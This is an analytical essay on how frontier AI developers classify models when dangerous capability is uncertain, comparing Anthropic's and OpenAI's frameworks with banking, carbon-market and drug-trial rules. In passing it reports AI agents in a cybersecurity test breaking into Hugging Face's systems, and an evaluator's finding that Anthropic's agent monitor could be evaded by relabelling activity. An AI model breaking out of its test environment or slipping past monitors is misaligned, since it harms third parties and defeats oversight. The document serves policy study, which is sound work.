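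Extra duties less easily explain why Anthropic avoided saying that Opus 4.6 might have crossed AI R&D-4, because it took on the main one anyway. There may have been an indirect burden, since treating the model as having crossed that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it was far enough below the next one, AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security. But the evidence differed too. Anthropic had specific reasons to think that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's job, and the virus instructions still contained errors that would have made them fail. Three decisions by one company are too few to separate the effect of the extra duties from that of the evidence.

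### The zone of ambiguity

When a model crossed one of its thresholds, Anthropic planned to apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In its February 2026 assessment, the company reported that the plan to persuade others had mostly failed. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

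The round-up rule required stricter safeguards when Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability, and the company credited its policy with making it develop better ones. But precaution gave it only "a weak external case" for action across the industry. When a company adopts stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a danger, a government gains little evidence about whether the danger exists. The precaution protected people from misuse of Anthropic's models, but other developers could reasonably reply that nobody had shown theirs to be dangerous.

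Slow studies did little to resolve the doubt, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Opus 4.5 came out six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 about three months after that. A late finding that an old model significantly helps novices is still useful, because a more capable model probably helps them too. But a reassuring result about an old model does not show that its successor is safe. A developer that hopes to avoid the strict tier therefore has little to gain from even a decisive study if it takes longer than the interval between models.

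### What replaced the tiers

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the round-up rule. Anthropic still uses the ASL names for its existing safeguards, but no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, which it had found too rigid. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

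The changes affected each of the doubtful classifications:

- Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against people with basic training who seek chemical or biological weapons. This plan does not depend on proving that a particular model is dangerous.
- For new kinds of chemical or biological weapon with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, it will extend similar safeguards to more uses of its models. It recommends that the industry go further, probably with much stronger security, but does not promise to do so alone.
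- A new threshold for sabotage applies when AI systems have enough access and ability for serious sabotage to be "plausible". Developers can begin with a simple argument that the risk is low, and need a stronger one as the risk becomes harder to rule out.
- The question about junior researchers has gone. The new threshold for AI research is the ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

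The sabotage threshold is more gradual than the old rule. A small doubt calls for a small amount of evidence, and Anthropic does not have to decide on a particular day that a model has crossed a line. But the new research threshold closely resembles the old AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security under version 2.2. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises research into better security, extensive monitoring and outside review, but no particular level of security. It defended the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promises to delay development, though, if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures.

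Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Outside experts must review the report if it covers models that have reached the new research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Later versions adjusted the thresholds again. Readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic did not consider this a significant substantive change, but the two readings could have given different answers, since the median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey had already estimated a doubling of productivity. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for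 new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely.

### Too little time to test

Nothing in the system cards suggests that the round-up rule made Anthropic avoid testing. The policy required tests, and the company published many results that weakened its own case. But the rule may have affected which questions it studied. Once Opus 4 was under ASL-3, the trials with human experts in the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards concerned the higher weapons threshold, where a reassuring result could still spare the company a stricter tier. The incentive model would predict this, but Anthropic also kept supporting research on a question that was unlikely to save it money, as the laboratory trial shows.

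The promise of sabotage reports had a clearer effect on testing. Because Anthropic would write the reports whatever its AI R&D-4 tests showed, it no longer expected those tests to be "load-bearing". It decided to stop running one saturated test suite and began measuring how much its models sped up real work inside the company.

Lack of time seems to have been a bigger obstacle to good testing than the burden of a higher tier. The original policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic found that this schedule led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, and so could have underestimated the model. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but extended the interval between tests to six months.

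A longer interval between required tests does not help if new models arrive faster. Anthropic admitted that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing Opus 4.6 itself, which could let a model with harmful goals influence the results. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had such goals. According to Mowshowitz, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of the model.

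## What did OpenAI and other AI developers do when they were unsure?

OpenAI has also applied stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that a model needed them, but it has no general round-up rule like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A High model needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. By severe harm, OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

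### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the real threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores and other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

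This process has no default for a model whose classification is still uncertain after a deep dive, although some of its steps are cautious. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

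OpenAI must run automated tests on every new frontier model before release, so it cannot keep one in a lower tier by leaving it untested. But it can choose how much to investigate after those tests. Its incentive to order a deep dive depends on how its leaders would treat the model without one, which the framework leaves to their judgment.

### Fourteen months of doubt about biology

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. A model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with basic relevant training, create a known biological or chemical threat. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the release, says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but was taking a precautionary approach.

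The evidence was mixed. The model did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. But when SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that a beginner would still need practical skills. They also thought its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

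OpenAI was cautious mainly because small improvements add up. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was only slightly better. A company that asks only whether a model is much more dangerous than the last one could cross a threshold in small steps without noticing. But OpenAI did not round up everything. It found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 at hacking, and left it below High in cybersecurity.

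Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same precautionary wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5. After that, the wording varied. In February 2026, the biology section for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, described it as High without calling this a precaution. In May, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extended the High designation to one of OpenAI's quick-answer models for the first time. In June, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) that a model specialised for biology had "met our threshold for High capability" in the company's tests.

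That falls short of confirmation because the tests were benchmarks, and a good score does not show that a novice could use the model's help in a laboratory. In September, OpenAI took the precaution again with its new flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "precautionarily treated as High" in biology and adds that laboratory studies with people may still change this conclusion.

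Astra's benchmark results were largely inconclusive. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be too easy for current models and was considering retiring them. Without those two, Astra scored above the threshold on one test and below it on the other.

One of the three passes also depended on a round-up rule within the test itself. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions about practical knowledge correctly, or 63%, which was below the 80% threshold. It refused or only partly answered another 16, as OpenAI had trained it to do with dangerous questions. OpenAI counted these as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Counting them this way prevents safety training from hiding a dangerous ability, but it also makes the test less precise as models refuse more. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI avoided the problem by testing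 a version of Astra without this training. It had less to gain from doing the same for the High threshold, because it already had the High safeguards.

### Tests that can only clear a model

OpenAI made its first precautionary designation in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering serious weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It had a benchmark for each skill. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability.

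These were rule-out tests, like most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the consistency benchmark, up from 87%, and completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

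The next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, did slightly worse, completing 11 of the 15 simulated attacks. OpenAI still treated it as High, again because it could not be certain. In the same month, however, OpenAI's tests ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement. A developer can therefore still gain from testing in an area where its models are well below the threshold.

By July, OpenAI was treating its new models as High in cybersecurity and testing whether they had reached the next tier, Critical, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The models found weaknesses and parts of attacks but could not complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves, so OpenAI kept them below Critical. Anthropic's research had also turned to the next tier for weapons once the company accepted the lower one.

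OpenAI's caution sometimes inconvenienced its users. The safeguards for Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards, but they sometimes interfered with harmless work. Users could retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Astra, August to September 2026

Reaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity has much more serious consequences for OpenAI. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

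OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did with software tools, including during training and testing.

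On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted staff, who had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is also a round-up rule, applied to single events. Many Astra projects and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold. OpenAI also said that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards at every stage from training to release.

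On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra had a perfect score on one public benchmark, but it might have learned about some of the software weaknesses included in the benchmark during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 recently disclosed weaknesses, and Astra did much better on it than Astra's predecessor did. In the expert assessments, Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in well-protected software and produced working attacks.

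OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features.

### Did the cost of the tier prompt the tests?

OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its doubts about Astra's hacking ability, but had not resolved its doubts about biology after almost 14 months. The burden of the Critical tier may explain some of this difference. After 7 August, OpenAI was already restricting Astra as if it might be Critical, so a reassuring test result could have let much of the paused work resume. A bad result would have added little to the burden, provided the new safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. The earlier incentive model predicts that a developer will test in this situation.

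The framework required a halt for a Critical model without specified safeguards, so a developer that had not yet specified any would have a strong reason to stay at "cannot rule out". OpenAI spent August defining and installing stricter controls, and only then announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. This order of events is consistent with a company being more willing to classify a model as Critical once doing so no longer requires a halt. But the evidence also became stronger during those weeks, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

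The kind of test available probably mattered more than the burden of the tier. An expert can ask a model to break into a copy of a well-protected system and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can ethically let novices build a biological weapon, so researchers rely on benchmarks and on trials with harmless substitutes. The cybersecurity test was decisive because Astra was capable enough to succeed. A failure would have been less conclusive, because OpenAI would have had to show that no better method could have made Astra succeed.

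OpenAI had other reasons for its precautions. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, starting before the announcement about Astra. It held back its largest training run for longer, until 28 August, while it set stricter safety and security requirements.

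The monitoring also has more than one cause. OpenAI required it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in tests or in a certain kind of training, whether or not they might be Critical. The decision of 7 August extended it to every other use of tools by Astra. Only that extension resulted from the possible Critical designation, so the 20% figure does not measure the designation's effect alone. The planned revision of the framework has two causes too. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links it to the break-in, and the summary links it to Astra's test results.

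The break-in also shows that testing for a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. In the incentive model, the harm a test may do should count as a reason against running it, and that harm could be large for an AI model that is good at hacking. Strict safeguards reduce this harm but can delay the tests. The Astra work that OpenAI paused in August included evaluations. Without them, OpenAI might not have been able to find out whether the restrictions were necessary, so it moved safety research into the more secure environments first.

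### Early warnings and middle zones

Google handles doubt by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set low enough to show when a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response, but does not automatically move it to a higher tier. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level, and Google sped up its work on safeguards.

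How low the alert must be depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and Google tests every three months. The alert should be at 65 or lower, or at 60 if the test is accurate only to within 5 points. This resembles the safety buffer that Caputo and colleagues proposed, except that a model inside their buffer already counts as being in the higher tier. An ambiguous result under Google's scheme has milder consequences for the developer, who therefore has less reason to avoid the test. The scheme also gives less protection if a model improves faster than expected.

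The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses a separate tier for the doubtful range. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it describes a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red zone in which developers should suspend work or withhold the model. It found no model in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models it examined were in the yellow zone, and said firmer conclusions would require a more detailed study.

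A middle zone replaces one large increase in safeguards with two smaller ones. If full safeguards cost 10 units and the yellow zone's cost 3, an ambiguous result costs the developer 3 instead of 10. The developer then has less to fear from a first test, but also less to gain from a second test that could clear the model. Category inflation can also affect the zone, since most models may belong in it. People can at least tell from the name that a case is doubtful, whereas OpenAI uses "High" for both suspected and established abilities.

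### Has anyone reversed a designation?

The table shows when OpenAI and Anthropic first took precautions for each threshold, and also includes GPT-5. It leaves out later models that inherited a designation.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Further tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic training make weapons | Quick tests of newer models and a laboratory trial | Unresolved |
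| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Benchmarks on later models | Unresolved |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, biology | Benchmarks on later models | Unresolved |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Harder tests of later models | Unresolved for this model, but Astra later crossed the higher threshold |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Replacing a junior researcher | Staff survey before release | Anthropic ruled it out but wrote the extra report anyway |
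| August 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | New benchmark and expert assessments | Confirmed on 1 September |

Anthropic never placed Opus 4.6 in the higher tier. Of the other five cases, the companies confirmed one, left four unresolved and reversed none.

In the incentive model, a developer in the strict tier pays for a test only if it thinks the chance of leaving that tier is high enough. A developer that has never seen a strict classification reversed may think the chance is low. Leaving the tier may also save little if the developer's next model will need the same safeguards anyway, as seemed to be the case after Claude Opus 4.

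However, the lack of reversals does not prove that the companies were unwilling to reverse a designation. Even if each designation had an independent 30% chance of reversal, all five would still stand about one time in six. AI models also improve quickly, so a designation that was a false alarm in July may be correct for the model released in December. OpenAI has said that new laboratory studies could change its view on biology. If they do, whether OpenAI relaxes the safeguards will be better evidence of its willingness to reverse than anything in the table.

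### What outsiders hear

News reports and executives can present a precautionary classification as a finding about what a model can do. Fortune (2025) reported that the High designation for ChatGPT agent "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it had no definitive evidence of this. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

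This could eventually produce the cry-wolf effect. People who read that a model can help novices build weapons, and then see no attacks, may conclude that the company exaggerated, although it had only said that it could not rule the danger out. These articles show that journalists covered the first High designations in biology and cybersecurity and, in Axios's case, the first Critical one, but not that outsiders now pay less attention. First designations are news, so a better test would be whether customers, governments and security teams respond more slowly to the fifth or tenth.

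## How can a rule be cautious and still reward measurement?

A developer gains nothing from a study that halves the uncertainty about a product's risk if the remaining uncertainty keeps the product in a strict tier. Regulators in banking, carbon markets and drug safety have faced the same problem, and the EU's rules for AI now include measures similar to some of their solutions.

### A charge that shrinks with the doubt

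Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on their loans. In the EU, some banks may calculate how much capital they need from their own estimates of how often borrowers default and how much the bank then loses. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) require these banks to add a margin of conservatism to each estimate to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose 2% of a bank's past borrowers defaulted, and the bank must use the upper end of a one-sided 90% confidence interval as its default rate. With records on 1,000 borrowers it would use about 2.6%, and with records on 10,000 about 2.2%. Halving the margin above 2% takes four times as many records, so each extra record lowers the rate by less than the last, but more data always lowers it. Under a round-up rule, more data would make no difference until the bank had enough to change tier.

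However, adding a margin for known faults can discourage banks from looking for them. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2017), banks must identify every deficiency that biases an estimate or adds uncertainty beyond the general estimation error. But a bank that searches its data carefully may end up with a larger margin than a careless bank with the same faults, because the margin covers only the faults a bank has noticed. Supervisors therefore need to check how well banks have searched.

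Measuring uncertainty is also expensive. Management Solutions' *Simplification assessment credit risk framework* (2026) reports that the EBA has proposed simplifying the margin because some modelling costs are out of proportion to the benefits. The simpler methods would include standard cautious treatments, which Capco's *EU Banking Supervision Simplification part 2* describes as optional. A consultation reply, *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk*, warns that these treatments help only if supervisors don't use them as benchmarks for banks with more advanced models.

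The size of a standard margin determines which banks will still measure. In the example, the bank with 1,000 records has a margin of 0.57 percentage points, and the bank with 10,000 has a margin of 0.18. A standard margin of 0.6 would give both a reason to calculate their own. If it were 0.4, the bank with fewer records would use the standard margin and hold too little capital for its uncertainty.

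Carbon markets can use a similar charge. A company earns credits by cutting emissions, but someone has to estimate how many tonnes it cut. In *Pricing Monitoring Uncertainty in Climate Policy*, Bellassen and Shishlov (2017) compare three policies: prescribing how uncertain the measurements may be, setting a minimum standard of certainty, and reducing a company's credits in proportion to the uncertainty.

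Under the model's simplest assumptions, the regulator gains nothing by reducing uncertainty, because errors are as likely to be too high as too low and roughly cancel out over many projects. The regulator does gain when companies know more about their projects than it does. Suppose a crude formula credits every project with 100 tonnes at €10 a tonne, and each tonne costs €9 to cut. Half of the projects would cut 60 tonnes and half would cut 140. A company with a smaller project spends €540 and earns €1,000, while one with a larger project would spend €1,260 for the same €1,000. Only the smaller projects join, so each credit represents 0.6 tonnes. With accurate measurement, both kinds would join and every credit would represent a full tonne.

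For voluntary schemes, Bellassen and Shishlov conclude that the regulator should either discount credits for uncertainty or let companies choose their own precision within a limit. This conclusion is much stronger for projects whose only income is from credits. In a mandatory scheme, a regulator with enough information does better to prescribe a reasonable level of uncertainty. These results come from a model of profit-maximising companies, so they show when a discount should work but not how well any existing scheme has worked.

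A discount also has to be large enough that reducing it pays for better measurement. *Review of monitoring uncertainty requirements in the CDM* (Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014) found that monitoring, reporting and verification under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN offset scheme, cost from several cents to €1.20 or more per tonne, depending on the project. If a company loses 1% of its credits for each percentage point of uncertainty, reducing uncertainty from 20% to 5% is worth €1.50 a tonne when credits sell for €10. At a price of €2 it is worth only €0.30, which would not pay for the more expensive methods.

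### A limit on the upper bound

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset. This can lead to torsade de pointes, a life-threatening heart rhythm disturbance. In 2005 the international guideline ICH E14 recommended that companies study the effect in a "thorough QT" trial. *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) describes the usual design, in which one group receives the normal dose, another a higher dose, a third a placebo, and a fourth a drug known to lengthen the interval. The fourth group shows whether the trial could have detected an effect.

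*Should you run a dedicated TQT study* explains that, to pass, a company must show that the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. Uncertainty therefore counts against the drug, as it does under a round-up rule, and a small estimated effect may not be enough. But the company can reduce the uncertainty by running a larger trial.

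Suppose individual results vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and a company compares a drug group with a placebo group at one point in time. The drug appears to lengthen the interval by 4 milliseconds. With 10 people in each group, the upper bound is 11.4 milliseconds and the drug fails. With 40 in each group, the same 4-millisecond difference gives an upper bound of 7.7 milliseconds and the drug passes. The table shows the chance of passing for drugs with different true effects.

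| True effect | 10 people per group | 40 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milliseconds | 47% | 93% |
| 10 milliseconds | 5% | 5% |
| 12 milliseconds | 2% | 0.6% |

Under the upper-bound rule, a larger trial helps the company if the drug is safe and hurts it slightly if the drug is not. If regulators looked only at whether the average was below 10 milliseconds, a company with a 12-millisecond drug would prefer a small trial, because the drug would pass 33% of the time, compared with 19% in a large one. Using the upper bound removes that reward for imprecision.

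Under the guideline, a drug close to the limit needs a large trial to pass. A drug with a measured effect of 9 milliseconds would need about 540 people in each group. Larger trials reduce only random error. If the QT interval exaggerates or understates a drug's danger to patients, measuring it more precisely will not correct that. Similarly, adding questions to an AI benchmark reduces uncertainty about a model's score, but not about whether the score reflects what someone could do with the model's help.

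Critics say E14 made companies so wary of QT effects that they dropped useful drugs. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reports that 46 of 205 US drug applications involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval, and that 41 of those 46 were approved with restrictions on their labels. The magazine credits the guideline with preventing deaths from new drugs but lists risk aversion as a drawback.

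These figures can't show how many useful drugs companies abandoned, because a drug dropped early never reaches an application. Among drugs that did reach one, lengthening the QT interval seldom led to rejection. A company that treated the 10-millisecond limit as a ban would therefore have overestimated the tier cost, although a restrictive label can still reduce sales.

In December 2015, according to the revision history in ICH (2022), regulators changed their advice on a cheaper method called concentration-response analysis. Researchers measure drug concentrations in people's blood alongside their QT intervals, often during early trials that the company needs anyway, and estimate how the effect on the QT interval grows with concentration. The revised text, which Clario's *ECG evaluation in early clinical trials* quotes, allows this analysis to be the main basis for classifying a drug. The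 analysis can also replace the comparison with a known QT-lengthening drug if the data cover concentrations far enough above those patients will experience.

The new method still requires the upper bound of a two-sided 90% confidence interval, which is the same as that of a one-sided 95% interval, to be below 10 milliseconds. Regulators therefore made testing cheaper without weakening the limit. In the incentive model, a test that costs 3 units and has a 60% chance of clearing a product is worth running only if the tier cost is above 5 units. If the test costs 1 unit, it is worth running at any tier cost above 1.7 units.

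### Provisional tiers with a deadline

A regulator can put a product whose risk is uncertain in the strict tier for a limited time and say in advance what evidence would move it to a lower tier. The effect on testing depends on what happens when that time ends.

Suppose the strict tier costs a developer 10 units a year, and a test that costs 2 units and takes six months has a 30% chance of clearing the product. If the placement lapses after a year, the test can save only the second half-year's cost, which is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units on average. That is less than the test costs, so the developer waits. If an uncleared product stays in the strict tier for another four years, the test is worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 units on average, so the developer runs it.

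However, a placement that continues by default gives the regulator little reason to hurry. One solution is to set a deadline for each side. The developer has to submit evidence to leave the tier, and the regulator has to rule on it within a fixed period. President Reagan's secrecy order, for example, gave officials 30 days to rule.

The deadline also has to suit the product. With a one-year deadline, the decision about Claude Opus 4 would have come after Anthropic had already replaced the model.

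### Labels for unresolved cases

A regulator can label doubtful products separately from confirmed hazards while requiring the same safeguards for both, as in the 1,000-product example. The pregnancy labels showed that the distinction has to appear where busy people will look.

But such a label can make testing less attractive, because a confirmed hazard now looks worse than an unresolved one. With a strict default and a tier cost of 10, the vague test from the incentive model has an expected cost of 9 and a 20% chance of confirming a hazard. If a confirmed hazard costs the developer a further R in lost sales, the expected cost rises to 9 + 0.2R. This exceeds the tier cost of 10 when R is above 5, and the developer will then stop testing.

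Labelling untested products separately from those with ambiguous results can restore the incentive to test. If customers' dislike of the word "untested" costs a developer 2 units, leaving the product untested costs 12 in total. The developer will then test if R is below 15. This works only if customers notice the label and care about it, and the car park owner's customers in California would not.

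### Credit for a thorough but unclear test

Under an ordinary round-up rule with a strict default, a developer who tests and gets an ambiguous result is treated the same as one who never tested, but has also paid for the test. A regulator could instead reduce the burden for developers who tested properly. The EPA did something similar when it used a threefold children's safety factor, instead of the tenfold default, for some pesticides with incomplete data.

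The vague test, for example, was not worth running at a tier cost of 4. If an ambiguous result cost 2 instead of 4, the test's expected cost would fall from 4.8 to 3.8, and the developer would run it.

Too large a reduction for ambiguous results encourages developers to choose vague tests. At a tier cost of 10, the developer prefers the decisive test as long as an ambiguous result costs more than 5. If an ambiguous result costs only 4, the vague test has an expected cost of 6 and the decisive test 6.4, so the developer chooses the vague one. The regulator could limit the reduction to decisive tests, but a developer with a tier cost of 4 would then go back to not testing. The best reduction also depends on the hazard, since every product that receives it might be dangerous.

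### Tests that the developer does not control

All of these designs let the developer decide whether to test, but regulators can remove that choice by requiring an outside evaluation. In an expert survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk. Between 66% and 75% said the same of whistleblower protections. These are opinions about what would work, given when there was little experience to draw on.

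In 2026, AI companies began to let evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. In March, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent's activity could escape monitoring if a single setting was changed to relabel it. An outsider who could only send questions to the model would probably not have found this flaw.

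METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information from their report, except in an agreed description of the work.

A company can still influence the results by choosing when to invite evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off assessments when they expect good results. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, make preparation harder but are difficult to organise securely. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with public reports at least every quarter. They acknowledge that long-term evaluators may lose some independence,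 and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

An agreement may also contain an exit clause, which lets the company block publication of the findings. The public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause makes a company more willing to take part, and its staff can fix faults even if nobody publishes them. But the public may never hear about the worst results.

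How much the public loses when a company blocks a report depends on what people infer from the missing findings. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find serious faults in three. The companies block those three reports and one favourable report that contains trade secrets. Readers see six favourable reports and four notices that omit the findings. Three of the four blocked reports describe serious faults, so a reader who knew that this was typical would treat a notice as a warning. With only two pilots so far, nobody knows what is typical, and a company can plausibly say that it was protecting trade secrets.

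Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies be allowed to remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and not to block findings. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, unresolved ones would go to a government body. For a risk classification, the government's access matters most. A regulator can classify a product correctly from a confidential report, so a company could keep a clause that lets it opt out of publication without being able to hide bad results from the people who decide the product's tier.

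Evaluators also need protection from the companies they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest a promise not to sue over work done in good faith, a ban on payments that depend on the result, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the company. Without these protections, an evaluator could have the same incentive as the developer to avoid looking where a bad result seems likely.

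### Which designs does the EU code contain?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The code's rules on severe risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted.

| Design | What the code contains |
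|---|---|
| Charge that shrinks with doubt | A safety margin that must reflect uncertainty, but no formula |
| Limit on an upper bound | None |
| Provisional status with a deadline | Six months to act if a model loses the basis for its lighter treatment |
| Separate label for unresolved cases | None |
| Credit for thorough testing | Only indirectly, through a smaller safety margin |
| External testing | Required, with two exceptions |
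| Protection for people who report bad results | Firm for some outside evaluators, weaker for staff |

Companies that sign the code define their own risk tiers, based on what a model can do. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin must account for the chance that the model will improve after the test, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, or that someone will get around the safeguards.

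A safety margin that accounts for test error can reward better measurement. Suppose a company's next risk tier begins at a score of 80, and the company expects later improvements to add 5 points to a model's score. If its test is accurate to within 10 points, the model must score below 65 to stay in the lower tier. If the test is accurate to within 4 points, that limit rises to 71. But the company also chooses the margin, so it could raise the limit by arguing for a smaller margin instead of improving the test. The main constraint is that it must explain the margin in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules, and state what would invalidate its justification.

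The testing duties make it harder to produce a convenient result. Companies must use up-to-date methods and match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly had three working days to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The report must contain all relevant results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A company that runs a test ten times and reports only the best run therefore breaks the code.

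Outside evaluators must also test the model, but a company can go ahead without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This works like a penalty default, except that the company sets the size of the penalty. A company that adds almost nothing to its safety margin has little reason to search harder.

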